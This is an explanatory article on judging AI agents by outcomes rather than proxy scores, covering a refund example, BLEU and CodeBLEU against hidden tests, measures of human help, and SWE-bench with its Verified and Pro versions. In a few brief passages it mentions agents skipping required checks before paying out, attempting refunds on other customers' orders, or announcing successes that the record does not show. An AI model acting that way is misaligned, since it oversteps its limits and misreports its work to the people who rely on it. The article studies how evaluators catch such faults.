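# Judging AI agents by results: task completion, bug fixing and unaided transactions compared with proxy scores

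## Outcomes, proxies and what "without human help" means

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal in several steps and acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment system. For example, an agent handling a shop refund looks up the order, applies the policy and moves the money, whereas a chatbot can only explain the policy. Developers and researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. Some rules measure how closely the agent's output resembles an answer that people prepared beforehand, while others check whether what the user wanted has happened. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft US guidance.

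*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines four terms. A task is one test with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task. The transcript is the full record of what the agent wrote and did during a trial. The outcome is the state of the environment (in practice, some database or file system) when the trial ends. If a flight-booking agent finishes by announcing a successful booking, the announcement is part of the transcript, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

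A grader is the program, AI model or person that scores an agent's attempt. Many graders compare the agent's output with a reference answer, which is a solution that people wrote or approved. Similarity to a reference answer is a typical proxy score, a measure used in place of the goal itself. An outcome test checks whether the agent achieved the required result, by whatever method. The distinction is less sharp than these definitions suggest, as an ordinary refund shows.

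### One refund, scored four ways

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her $60 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's agent should confirm who she is, find the order, check that the policy covers breakage, refund $60 and tell her it has done so.

The easiest score to compute compares the agent's message with a reference reply written by an experienced member of staff. ROUGE, a common measure, counts the words and phrases that the two texts share. BERTScore uses a language model's numerical representations of text to estimate how similar the two texts are in meaning. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, object that both measures reward resemblance without verifying that the content is correct. "We have refunded your $60" scores well whether or not the refund was made, and writing $600 instead reduces the overlap by only one word.

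An agent whose replies match human operators' answers more closely can still close fewer conversations on its own. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built to answer customers' questions about a company's referral programme. One version was trained partly to match templates of operators' answers, and a grader that compared replies against those templates preferred it to a rival version in 74.2% of the pairs that were not ties. In a live trial with about 3,800 customers per version, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, while the rival closed 84.4%. The operators' replies were also doubtful references, because about a quarter of their factual claims were not fully supported by anything the agent could look up. An operator with the customer's file open can truthfully state a payment date, but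 an agent that writes the same sentence without the file is guessing.

The shop could instead compare the agent's actions with a reference sequence of tool calls: verify identity, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund, confirm. This check doesn't depend on wording, but it fails agents for harmless variation. An agent that looks up the order before verifying the customer fails, even if it refunds the right amount to the right person. Anthropic considers such checks too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. It advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took.

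Yet the sample refund task in the same guide requires three calls (an identity check, a refund of at most $100, a confirmation), along with a check on the refund record, a rubric for tone and a cap of ten turns. Checking steps can reveal faults that don't show in the outcome. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk where an agent can pay out without checking that the order qualifies. When a full refund is due, skipping the check produces the same reply and the same payment as doing the job properly. Mohammadi planted this and other faults in correct runs and had a language model look for them. Where the fault left the reply unchanged, a model that read only the request and the reply reported a fault in 34% to 76% of cases, depending on the type of fault, but it did so just as often on the faultless originals. When told to check each step, the same model caught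 every one of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. If the shop requires an eligibility check before any payment, an agent that skips it has failed, even if the customer qualified.

A grader can check the refund record after the agent has finished to establish whether a refund exists, and for which order and amount. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of simulated customer service, grades agents this way. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the final database must match the one correct state, and the agent's replies must contain the information the customer needed.

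An agent's own account cannot replace the record, because the agent may not know what happened. Payment systems, for example, sometimes reply only "processing". *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on twelve tasks that change a record, including refunds, bookings and invoice postings. The first call of the key operation returned an unclear status, and the operation had taken effect in only half the runs. An agent that retried without checking could issue a refund twice, and one that stopped could leave it unpaid. Fifteen open-weight models completed 67 of 180 runs where the operation had worked and only 14 of 180 where it had not, compared with 70 of 180 with ordinary replies. In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear reply came up, the agent did not successfully look up the true state or repeat the operation.

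An agent can behave badly and still leave a correct record. If it tries to refund somebody else's order and the system refuses, the database doesn't change, so checking only the record would miss the attempt. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) penalises the attempt separately for this reason. The record also doesn't prove that the customer received the money. Her card may have expired, or her bank may have returned the payment, while the shop's database still lists the refund as completed.

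The shop could ask the customer, but her verdict may well differ from the record check. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench. They judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the record check to be successes, and 33% of the runs that passed it to be failures or only partial successes. These figures are not error rates for the record check, because the participants had no refund of their own at stake. A pass-or-fail score also counts both a correct refusal and a completed request as passes, though customers experience them very differently.

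A user's verdict also depends on what the user has seen. In Li, Cao and colleagues' *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an AI model played users who asked agents to order food, send emails or book stays on copies of real websites. Of 800 such tasks that failed, the simulated users judged 56% to be done when the agent reported back, but only 27% once they saw what had changed on the site. Some of the failures were the checker's mistake. In 138 of 343 runs that lost points on these tasks, the user had asked the agent to stop for a draft or a review, and the checker marked the agent down for stopping. Across all types of task, only 62.7% of fully completed requests earned the top satisfaction rating. A language model produced these ratings, so they are weak evidence of how pleased real people would be, but the effect of seeing the site is hard to dispute.

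### Each score stands in for the next

Whether a score is a proxy or an outcome depends on the question. When an agent handles a refund, the wording of its reply is a proxy for whether it took the right steps, the steps are a proxy for whether the right record was made, and the record is a proxy for whether the money reached the customer's account. Even the money is a proxy for what the shop wants, which is a customer who got what she was owed and does not have to write again. The refund record is the outcome if an engineer is testing the link to the payment system, but it is a proxy if the question is whether the customer got her money.

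Stoianov and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own headline figure, because a conversation that closes without an operator may have solved the problem, or the customer may have given up. They therefore also tracked repeat contact within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% with the company's older scripted bot to 28.9% with the new agent. Evidence of this sort takes more time and work to collect. A program can compare two texts in a fraction of a second, but checking records requires a working copy of the shop, and a trial on real customers takes days or weeks.

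When a question has only one right answer, matching the reference answer is both a proxy and an outcome test. If the agent is asked how much the shop owes on the kettle, it should answer $60, and comparing its figure with the reference shows whether it succeeded. τ-bench also compares with a reference, but its reference is the final state of a database instead of a text. Resemblance to a reference answer is a poor score when a task has many good answers, or when the answer only reports on something the agent was supposed to do.

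### When the grader is wrong

A false pass is an attempt that the grader accepts although the agent did not achieve the goal. For example, a grader that only searches the reply for "$60" would accept "your refund is $40, $50 or $60". A false fail is an attempt that the grader rejects although the agent did achieve the goal. Anthropic reports one from CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing published research, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

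*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound benchmark. Outcome validity means that the grader returns "pass" if and only if the agent accomplished the task. SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real software bugs and grades the fixes with tests that the agent cannot see, fails this condition whenever a wrong fix passes because no test covers the case it breaks. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Some of τ-bench's airline requests are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct response leaves the record unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses scored 38%. The grader assessed those records correctly, but the tasks lacked task validity because an agent could pass them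 without knowing anything about airline rules.

### Who helped?

An agent completes a task unaided when it reaches the goal with no human correction, approval or rescue between the instruction and the result. To decide whether a run qualifies, evaluators need to know who set up the task, who supplied missing information, who approved the agent's actions, who corrected its errors and who judged the result.

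Somebody always has to set up an agent, but that work does not count as human help in any single run, because it comes before the instruction and serves every later conversation. Before the referral agent went live, for example, a separate AI model checked thousands of operators' claims against the available documents and records. Editors and developers reviewed its findings and used them to fill gaps in the agent's knowledge base and tools. If an employee has to rewrite each customer's request into terms that the agent can handle, that does count as human help.

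It is harder to decide whether supplying missing information counts as human help. A customer who gives her order number when asked does what she would do for a human clerk, but a supervisor who tells the agent which clause of the policy applies is doing part of its job. Counting only the times a person steps in would miss much of the information people give when the agent asks. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that on more complex tasks, the programming agent Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it.

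Experienced users of the same agent increasingly let it proceed without approving each action. Even when a person approves every step, the approvals may be a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that the agent then has more autonomy than the policy states. To check whether the review is genuine, an evaluator can measure how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch faulty proposals planted as a test.

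Human help can greatly raise an agent's score. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of work in professional software, one model completed 6.7% of a set of code editor tasks when working alone and 66.7% when a person could take over at will. The gain was much smaller when the agent had to decide when to ask for help, because it seldom asked. Such help is routine in commercial use. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a software company's study of its own system, counted every time a person had to steer, correct or guide the work, and found an average of 2.9 per request.

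A person who sorts an agent's good attempts from its bad ones is also helping it. This sorting matters for one common statistic, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds), but not for another, pass^k (the chance that all k succeed). El Filali and Bedar give the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³, about 97%, and its pass^3 is 0.7³, about 34%. The 97% figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked.

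Researchers measure human help in several ways. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts conversations into five levels, from the AI handling the task alone to continuous human involvement. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) counts human steps per agent step and how often the person hands control back. *HAS-Bench* (2026) uses a rescue rate, the share of tasks an agent fails alone that succeed once a person takes part.

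Suppose two refund agents, A and B, each settle 80 of 100 requests. A settles all 80 alone, while B settles 50 alone and 30 of the remaining 50 after a member of staff steps in, a rescue rate of 60%. Both have a completion rate of 80%, but B's unaided completion rate is only 50%, compared with 80% for A. If a shop replaced its staff with B because of the 80% completion rate, B would settle only about half of similar requests.

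The share of cases completed unaided doesn't measure how much work the remaining cases create. In the referral trial, a version trained to imitate a stronger model closed 82.2% of conversations without an operator, not far above the 78.6% for a version trained on operators' templates. But the first version cut operators' time per customer by 26.9% compared with the old bot, while the template version cut it by only 11.0%.

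## The same output scored two ways: textual similarity and working code

Computer code allows an unusually clean comparison between proxy scores and outcome tests. Researchers can measure how closely a program resembles a reference solution, then run the same program and see whether it works. Most of these comparisons concern models that write short pieces of code, and the earliest predate today's agents, but they test an argument that applies to agents too:

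1. Many different outputs can achieve the same goal.
2. A similarity score rewards resemblance to one of those outputs, or to a few.
3. An output can closely resemble a correct one and still fail completely.
4. The user wants the goal achieved.

A similarity score can therefore be too low for work that succeeds and too high for work that fails, so evaluators should, where possible, check whether the work achieved its goal. But it doesn't follow that these errors are common. If they are rare, or cancel out over many tasks, a similarity score might still rank systems correctly.

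### How BLEU scores a program

*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the best-known similarity score, BLEU, for machine translation. In *Machine Translation Evaluation*, Papineni (2002) accepts that a sentence has many correct translations. He therefore compared the output with one or more professional translations and treated closeness as a sign of quality. For translations into English from four languages, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Researchers later used the score for code, where nobody had shown comparable agreement.

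BLEU works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or symbols. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it, so an output gains nothing by repeating one common word. With the usual equal weights, the score is

BLEU = BP × exp[¼ (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄)]

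The exponential part is the fourth root of p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. Without this penalty, a model could score well by writing only a few words likely to match the reference.

Suppose a shop needs a function that adds up the prices in a basket, and the reference solution is this:

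```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s
```

One model copies it exactly, except that the last line reads `return p`. Another writes something much shorter, using Python's built-in function for sums:

```
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)
```

For a basket of $20, $30 and $10, the reference and the short version both return 60. The near-copy returns 10, the last price in the list.

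BLEU reverses the ranking, with the broken near-copy scoring 95 out of 100 and the short working version 20. If each name, number and symbol counts as one token, the reference and the near-copy both have 21 tokens. The wrong letter at the end of the near-copy mismatches one n-gram of each length, which leaves precisions of 20/21, 19/20, 18/19 and 17/18. Their product is 17/21, and its fourth root is 0.95. The short version has 11 tokens and precisions of 8/11, 5/10, 4/9 and 3/8, for which the same calculation gives 0.50. The brevity penalty of e^(1 − 21/11), about 0.40, then cuts its score to 0.20.

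Running the code on this basket exposes the error. A basket with a single item would not, because the last price would also be the total. Even an outcome test can therefore miss an error, depending on the inputs chosen.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, give a similar example, in which changing `return y` to `return x` ruins a function that averages a list and still leaves a BLEU score of 95.47. They designed a replacement with four parts:

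CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

Weighted BLEU gives programming keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens. The syntax match is the share of the reference's grammatical structures that appear in the output, regardless of variable names. The data-flow match checks whether each variable gets its value from the same place as in the reference, so it can detect when a function returns the wrong variable.

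CodeBLEU reduces both of BLEU's errors without removing either. A correct program that differs from the reference only in a variable's name loses roughly a quarter to a third of its BLEU score, while its CodeBLEU score stays in the 80s. But each part of CodeBLEU has a weight of one quarter in Ren and colleagues' worked examples, so a program that fails the data-flow check altogether can still score up to 75. CodeBLEU also still compares a program with one particular solution, so the short version of `total` loses marks because its structure and data flow differ from the reference.

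### HumanEval: running the code instead

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) scored the same programs from Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, by textual similarity and by whether they worked. They argued that comparing a program with a reference can't account for the vast number of programs that do the same thing. They also pointed out that programmers usually judge new code by whether it passes tests.

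Their benchmark, HumanEval, consists of 164 Python problems. Each has a description of the function to write, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. In one problem, the function must return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, so that [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12. The researchers wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of the code hosting site GitHub, which contained solutions to many published problems. To grade an attempt, a program runs the model's function in an isolated environment and accepts it only if it passes every test. The largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and the general-purpose model GPT-3 solved none.

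Chen and colleagues then computed BLEU scores for Codex's solutions. They plotted four randomly chosen problems, and in each the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. The researchers concluded that a model's BLEU score could rise without the model writing more working programs. *VerilogEval* (2023) found the same overlap on two problems in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

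BLEU could still be useful if correct programs score higher on average, even though their scores overlap with those of incorrect ones. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) measured how well BLEU and CodeBLEU correlate with passing the tests on HumanEval problems in four programming languages. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.48 for BLEU and from 0.18 to 0.50 for CodeBLEU, depending on the language and the type of correlation. Both scores therefore give some indication of whether code works, but a far weaker one than BLEU gave of translation quality. *CodeBERTScore* also proposed its own measure, a version of BERTScore for code, which did better on average. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) found that this measure also correlated weakly with passing tests.

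### Comparisons with programmers' judgements

Programmers' grades, like tests, can be used to check a similarity score. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022) asked programmers to grade short Python solutions from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem), without telling them which model had written each one. BLEU gave nearly the same score to Codex and a version of an older system called tranX, at 33.0 and 33.1. The programmers' grades, converted to a scale of 100, were 59.9 for Codex and 40.1 for tranX. CodeBLEU scored Codex higher, but it could not distinguish between three versions of tranX that the programmers ranked clearly.

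In the same study, one model received undeserved credit when asked to join the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c'. It returned an unjoined set containing 'a', 'b' and 'b' again, and scored 48. A system that gave only answers like this would average about the same score as one that gave perfect answers half the time and useless ones the other half, even though only the second system would be useful.

To get more comparisons, Evtikhiev and colleagues created artificial systems by swapping some of each model's answers for better or worse ones. BLEU, which was designed for translation, disagreed with the programmers on 18% of the resulting pairs, and CodeBLEU, which was designed for code, disagreed on 17%. ChrF, a simple translation measure that compares runs of characters, did best at 8%.

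Smaller studies found similar gaps. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) checked 100 programs that ChatGPT had written from descriptions and found only 31 equivalent to the reference. A high CodeBLEU score did not reliably identify those 31. In *A Controlled Experiment of Different Code Representations for Learning-Based Bug Repair* (2021), one change to the way a model received code raised its BLEU score but lowered its repair accuracy.

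The programmers' grades also complicate the premise that users simply want the goal achieved. Programmers gave a 3 to code that did not yet solve the problem but needed only slight changes, because such code is useful to someone who can finish it. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* also suggests that experts may reject more code because they have stricter requirements for qualities such as clarity and efficiency. The user's goal can therefore include things that no test checks. This is a reason to define the goal more carefully, but it does not justify rewarding textual similarity.

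### Newer scores and model judges

By 2025 code researchers had largely adopted tests, but similarity scores were still common. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, counted 93 papers since 2021 that used CodeBLEU for evaluation. They then tested CodeBLEU and three newer scores on pairs of programs whose behaviour they could compare.

The test used 1,000 pairs of programs, one slow and one fast, that do the same job. CodeBLEU's scores correlated strongly (0.87) with how alike the two programs in each pair looked. A score that measured function would not depend on this similarity, so the result is direct evidence that CodeBLEU gives higher scores to code that resembles a particular solution.

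Dristi and Dwyer used a tool to make small changes to working programs, then kept the altered versions whose output differed from the original's on every one of about 1,000 generated inputs. CodeBLEU gave these broken copies an average score of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for pairs of programs that did the same job and 0.17 for solutions to unrelated problems. It therefore scored working alternatives above unrelated code but well below broken copies. The researchers built the broken copies to expose this weakness, so the results show how badly CodeBLEU can err, but not how often it errs on code that models write.

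CodeScore, one of the newer scores, is a language model trained to predict how well a program would do on tests. When it compared programs with a reference, it made the same mistake, giving 0.98 to the broken copies and 0.59 to the working alternatives. Its training data included the results of running code, but apparently few pairs of this kind. In an exploratory experiment, adding such pairs cut its error on new pairs by up to 85%. Other model judges need no reference. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports that one of them, ICE-Score, tracks both correctness and human preferences better than text matching does.

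A judge's verdict still depends on what it has to judge. Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), in *DevBench*, gave nine models 1,800 code completion tasks in six programming languages and scored the results with hidden tests, with similarity to a reference, and with a model judge. They modelled the tasks on patterns in over a billion interactions with real developers. The judge rated how relevant and helpful each completion was, without running it. Five of the models scored as follows, with similarity averaged over the six languages:

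| Model | Tests passed | Similarity (0–1) | Judge (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 0.58 | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 0.69 | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 0.53 | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 0.69 | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 0.59 | 9.22 |

Of the five, the one the judge rated highest passed the fewest tests. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.81 with those of people who scored 450 of the completions, so they were not unusual. More likely, code can look relevant and helpful to a person or a model and still not work.

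*DevBench* also provides evidence that models produce failing near-copies on their own. On tasks that test complex syntax, DeepSeek's completions were closer to the reference than GPT-5.5's (0.71 against 0.67), but only 32.4% of them passed, against 51.4% of GPT-5.5's. Kumarappan and colleagues read the failures and found that many were close to the reference but functionally wrong. On tasks that require understanding what the surrounding code is for, however, DeepSeek led on both similarity and tests. Similarity sometimes ranks models correctly, but an evaluator has to run the code to know when it does.

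### Matching the calls

Checking an agent's tool calls against a reference sequence, as the shop could do with its refund agent, is much like comparing two short programs by the operations they use. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) scored how well the function calls and arguments in generated fluid simulation programs matched a reference, and separately how faithful the resulting simulations were. Faithfulness did not correlate strongly with any other score, including call matching, and textual similarity correlated with almost nothing. The paper tested generated programs rather than agents dealing with customers, so the result applies to such agents only by analogy, but it suggests that choosing the expected operations does not reliably produce the expected result.

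Outcome tests can also go wrong when a task has more than one correct result. For graders that check the final state of a database, as τ-bench's does, Zhu and colleagues advise that the stored answer include every state a successful agent could leave. A grader that accepts only one state can penalize correct work for differing from the reference, as BLEU does. The problem is usually less serious than with BLEU, because agents that take quite different routes often leave identical records.

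### The defence of proxy scores

Researchers still use proxy scores largely because they take little time and effort to compute. Papineni wanted translation researchers to be able to "weed out bad ideas" constantly, without waiting for human judges, and BLEU takes seconds once the reference translations exist. Tests also run quickly, but they take a lot of work to write, and Evtikhiev and colleagues point out that every new language or type of task needs its own handmade set. Ren and colleagues add that running code requires the right compiler and enough computing power. Proxy scores are most useful for frequent checks during development, with a more demanding test before any important decision.

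Tests also cannot rank systems that all fail them. GPT-3 scored zero on HumanEval, and it would have scored zero whether its programs were nearly right or nonsense. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the example of removing empty entries, marked `None`, from a Python dictionary. One attempt filters the dictionary but would also discard zeros, while another just lists the values. Neither passes, but a programmer would much rather start from the first.

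Tests can give partial credit too. *CoreCodeBench* (2025) reports the share of tests that a model's code newly satisfies:

PassRate = (tests passed − tests that passed before any change) / (all tests − tests that passed before any change)

If 8 of 20 tests pass at the start and 14 pass afterwards, the rate is (14 − 8)/(20 − 8), or 50%. This measures how much of the required behaviour works, not how much repair the code needs. The faulty `total` function fails on almost every basket, but a programmer can fix it by changing one letter. A similarity score reflects how close the code is to working if the program follows the reference's approach. That is useful to a programmer who will finish the job, but of little use to a shop whose agent works unaided, because nobody is there to change the letter.

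Similarity can also help show where an attempt went wrong. Few of DeepSeek's syntax completions passed despite high similarity, and Kumarappan and colleagues infer that the model relied more on memorised patterns than on understanding. Low scores on both measures can reveal a weakness in one language, as with Claude Opus 4.7, which had a similarity of 0.12 and a pass rate of 9.9% in C#. Both diagnoses require the test results as well as the similarity scores. Some researchers now report both measures. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses tests as its main measure and gives CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L as additional descriptions, warning that similarity can vary even among correct solutions.

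Proxy scores are easiest to defend for outputs that no program can test, such as a translation or an apology to a customer. Human judgement is then the nearest thing to an outcome, and a proxy is reasonable if it agrees with that judgement on the task in question. That agreement has to be checked again for each kind of task, as BLEU's move from translation to code showed. Even the BLEU lead needed to trust a ranking varies between tasks. When two systems' scores differed significantly and by more than 10 points on Evtikhiev and colleagues' short Python problems, the programmers disagreed with the ranking in only 0.6% of cases. On a second set of tasks, which asked for code describing cards in the game Hearthstone, they disagreed in 27% of cases where the lead was significant and at least 4 points.

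Where a test is possible, the argument for using it is strong, although "the goal" may include more than the test covers. The technology executive Mustafa Suleyman took the same reasoning much further with his "modern Turing test", which would judge an AI by whether it could make money in the real world. For software, the more modest next step was to replace HumanEval's short, self-contained functions with bugs from real projects.

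## Fixing bugs in real repositories, graded by hidden tests

Programmers usually keep a project's code in a repository, which also records every past change. On GitHub, users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a code change, known as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. Many pull requests include new tests for the change. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used these records to build *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of problems that people had already solved.

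### From a merged change to a task

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, then ran each pull request's tests with and without the fix. A pull request became a task only if the software installed and ran properly and at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

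For each task, evaluators restore the repository to its state before the fix and give the model the text of the issue. They withhold the human fix, called the gold patch, and the tests that came with it. The model writes a patch that specifies the lines to add, remove or change. A grading program applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests.

Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the model solved the reported problem. Regression tests, which SWE-bench labels "pass-to-pass", pass both with and without the gold patch, so they check whether the model broke something that used to work. The model resolves the task only if its patch passes every test in both groups, and it gets no partial credit for passing most of them.

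On average, the issue is 195 words long, the repository holds 438,000 lines of code and the gold patch changes 33 of them. A median of 51 tests check existing functions, but in 60% of tasks only one test checks the fix itself.

### One issue, from report to verdict

The task django-11451 comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Augustin, in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported that one of Django's login functions did needless work. The function followed these steps:

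1. If there is no username, take the value of the site's own login field, such as an email address.
2. Look up that user in the database.
3. If there is no such user, hash the password anyway.
4. Otherwise, check the password.

Hashing is a deliberately slow calculation that scrambles a password. Django does it even for unknown users, because a faster response would reveal that an account does not exist.

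A site can offer several login methods, and someone using a different one may supply neither a username nor a password. The function nevertheless searched the database for a user with no username, which Django does not allow, and then hashed a missing password. Augustin suggested two extra lines:

```
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The ticket's history on Django's mailing list links the report to pull request 11451, which maintainers merged. To turn this into a test, evaluators give an agent the old code and Augustin's report, including his suggestion. The agent has to find the function and put the new lines between steps 1 and 2.

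A suitable fail-to-pass test would call the function without a username or password and count the database queries. The old code fails because it makes one query, and the repaired code passes because it makes none. Regression tests would check that ordinary logins still work. For example, if the agent put the new lines above step 1, the needless query would disappear, but email logins would fail because the function would return before reading the email address. A regression test that logs in by email would catch this.

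The bug report's title mentions only a missing username. If an agent checked only for that, the function would still query the database when it received a username without a password. The patch would fail only if a hidden test covered that combination.

Jimenez and colleagues describe a real failure of this kind. A model had to fix how Sphinx, a documentation tool, formatted one section when a certain setting was on. It edited the right function but made the function behave as if the setting were always on. A hidden test that turned the setting off exposed the error.

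In the first trials, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Unlike today's agents, it could not explore the repository and had to write a patch from files that a search program chose. With one common limit on the amount of text, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Even when the researchers supplied exactly the files that the gold patch edited, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8%.

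### SWE-bench Verified

By August 2024 the best agents resolved 20% of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI found that some of the other tasks were nearly impossible because the issue was too vague, the tests rejected correct fixes, or the repository was so hard to set up that tests failed whatever the agent did.

In one task from the machine learning library scikit-learn, the issue described a function that ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required the function to give a warning with the exact wording that programmers had settled on while discussing the pull request. An agent that saw only the issue had almost no chance of matching that wording.

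OpenAI and the benchmark's creators therefore had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewing each task. The reviewers rated from 0 to 3 how unclear the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale, or noted another serious problem. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some sound ones. OpenAI kept 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many as possible that would take a developer over an hour.

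OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at best 33.2% on the new set, SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original. Verified contains a larger share of quick tasks, which explains part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review removed tasks that agents could not reasonably solve.

### What Verified samples

Verified mainly tests whether an agent can find its way around a well-known Python project and make a small, clearly described repair. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, broke down the 500 tasks by the time that the reviewers thought an experienced engineer would need:

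| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |

Only three tasks had estimates above four hours. The estimates may be too low. When engineers attempted four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks for the evaluation group METR, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct all the estimates, but the number of lines changed also suggests that the repairs were small.

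An Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain classes 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as new features and 4% as reorganisation of existing code. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and over 80% come from five projects. Django already had the largest share of the original benchmark, with 850 of 2,294 tasks by the count in Willison (2026), *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

The way the benchmark was built explains much of this. A pull request that resolves one issue and adds a test for it is likely to be small and self-contained. The reviewers then removed unclear issues, including some that a programmer could have resolved by asking a colleague. The benchmark therefore rarely tests whether an agent can design a system or work out what a vague request means.

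Some researchers also object that reports like Augustin's give away the solution. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often suggest fixes and many projects ask for them. Such tasks are realistic, but an agent that resolves django-11451 shows that it can apply a suggested fix in the right place, which is easier than diagnosing the problem.

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, is harder to dismiss. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and the issues and their fixes are public. Jimenez and colleagues found little difference in most early models' performance on older and newer tasks, but Brand and Denain think it is safe to assume that current models have trained on these projects and their later changes.

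### SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI created *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with larger changes and some private code. The researchers report that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. They excluded very small edits, and their gold patches average 107 lines across 4.1 files. The 1,865 tasks come from 41 actively maintained projects, and the public ones cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. No project supplies more than about 100 tasks, so none can dominate as Django does in Verified.

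The tasks fall into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 startups' private repositories | Code private, scores published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Tasks and scores private |

The open-source projects use licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the projects, but the code could still end up in training data. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on similar tasks in the held-out set, its developer might have tuned it to the public set. Scale Labs does not plan to put the held-out results on its public leaderboards, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

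Larger tasks leave more room for misunderstanding. Human writers therefore rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of functions that the hidden tests would call. Without those names, an agent could build a working feature and still fail because it had given a function a different name. Engineers also ran the tests several times with the gold patch to remove any that passed only sometimes, and reviewers discarded tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

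These additions reduce false fails, but working them out is part of a programmer's job. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their setup measures whether a model can carry out a detailed specification, not how it handles ambiguity. In the first trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on the public set with 43.6%.

### The software around the model

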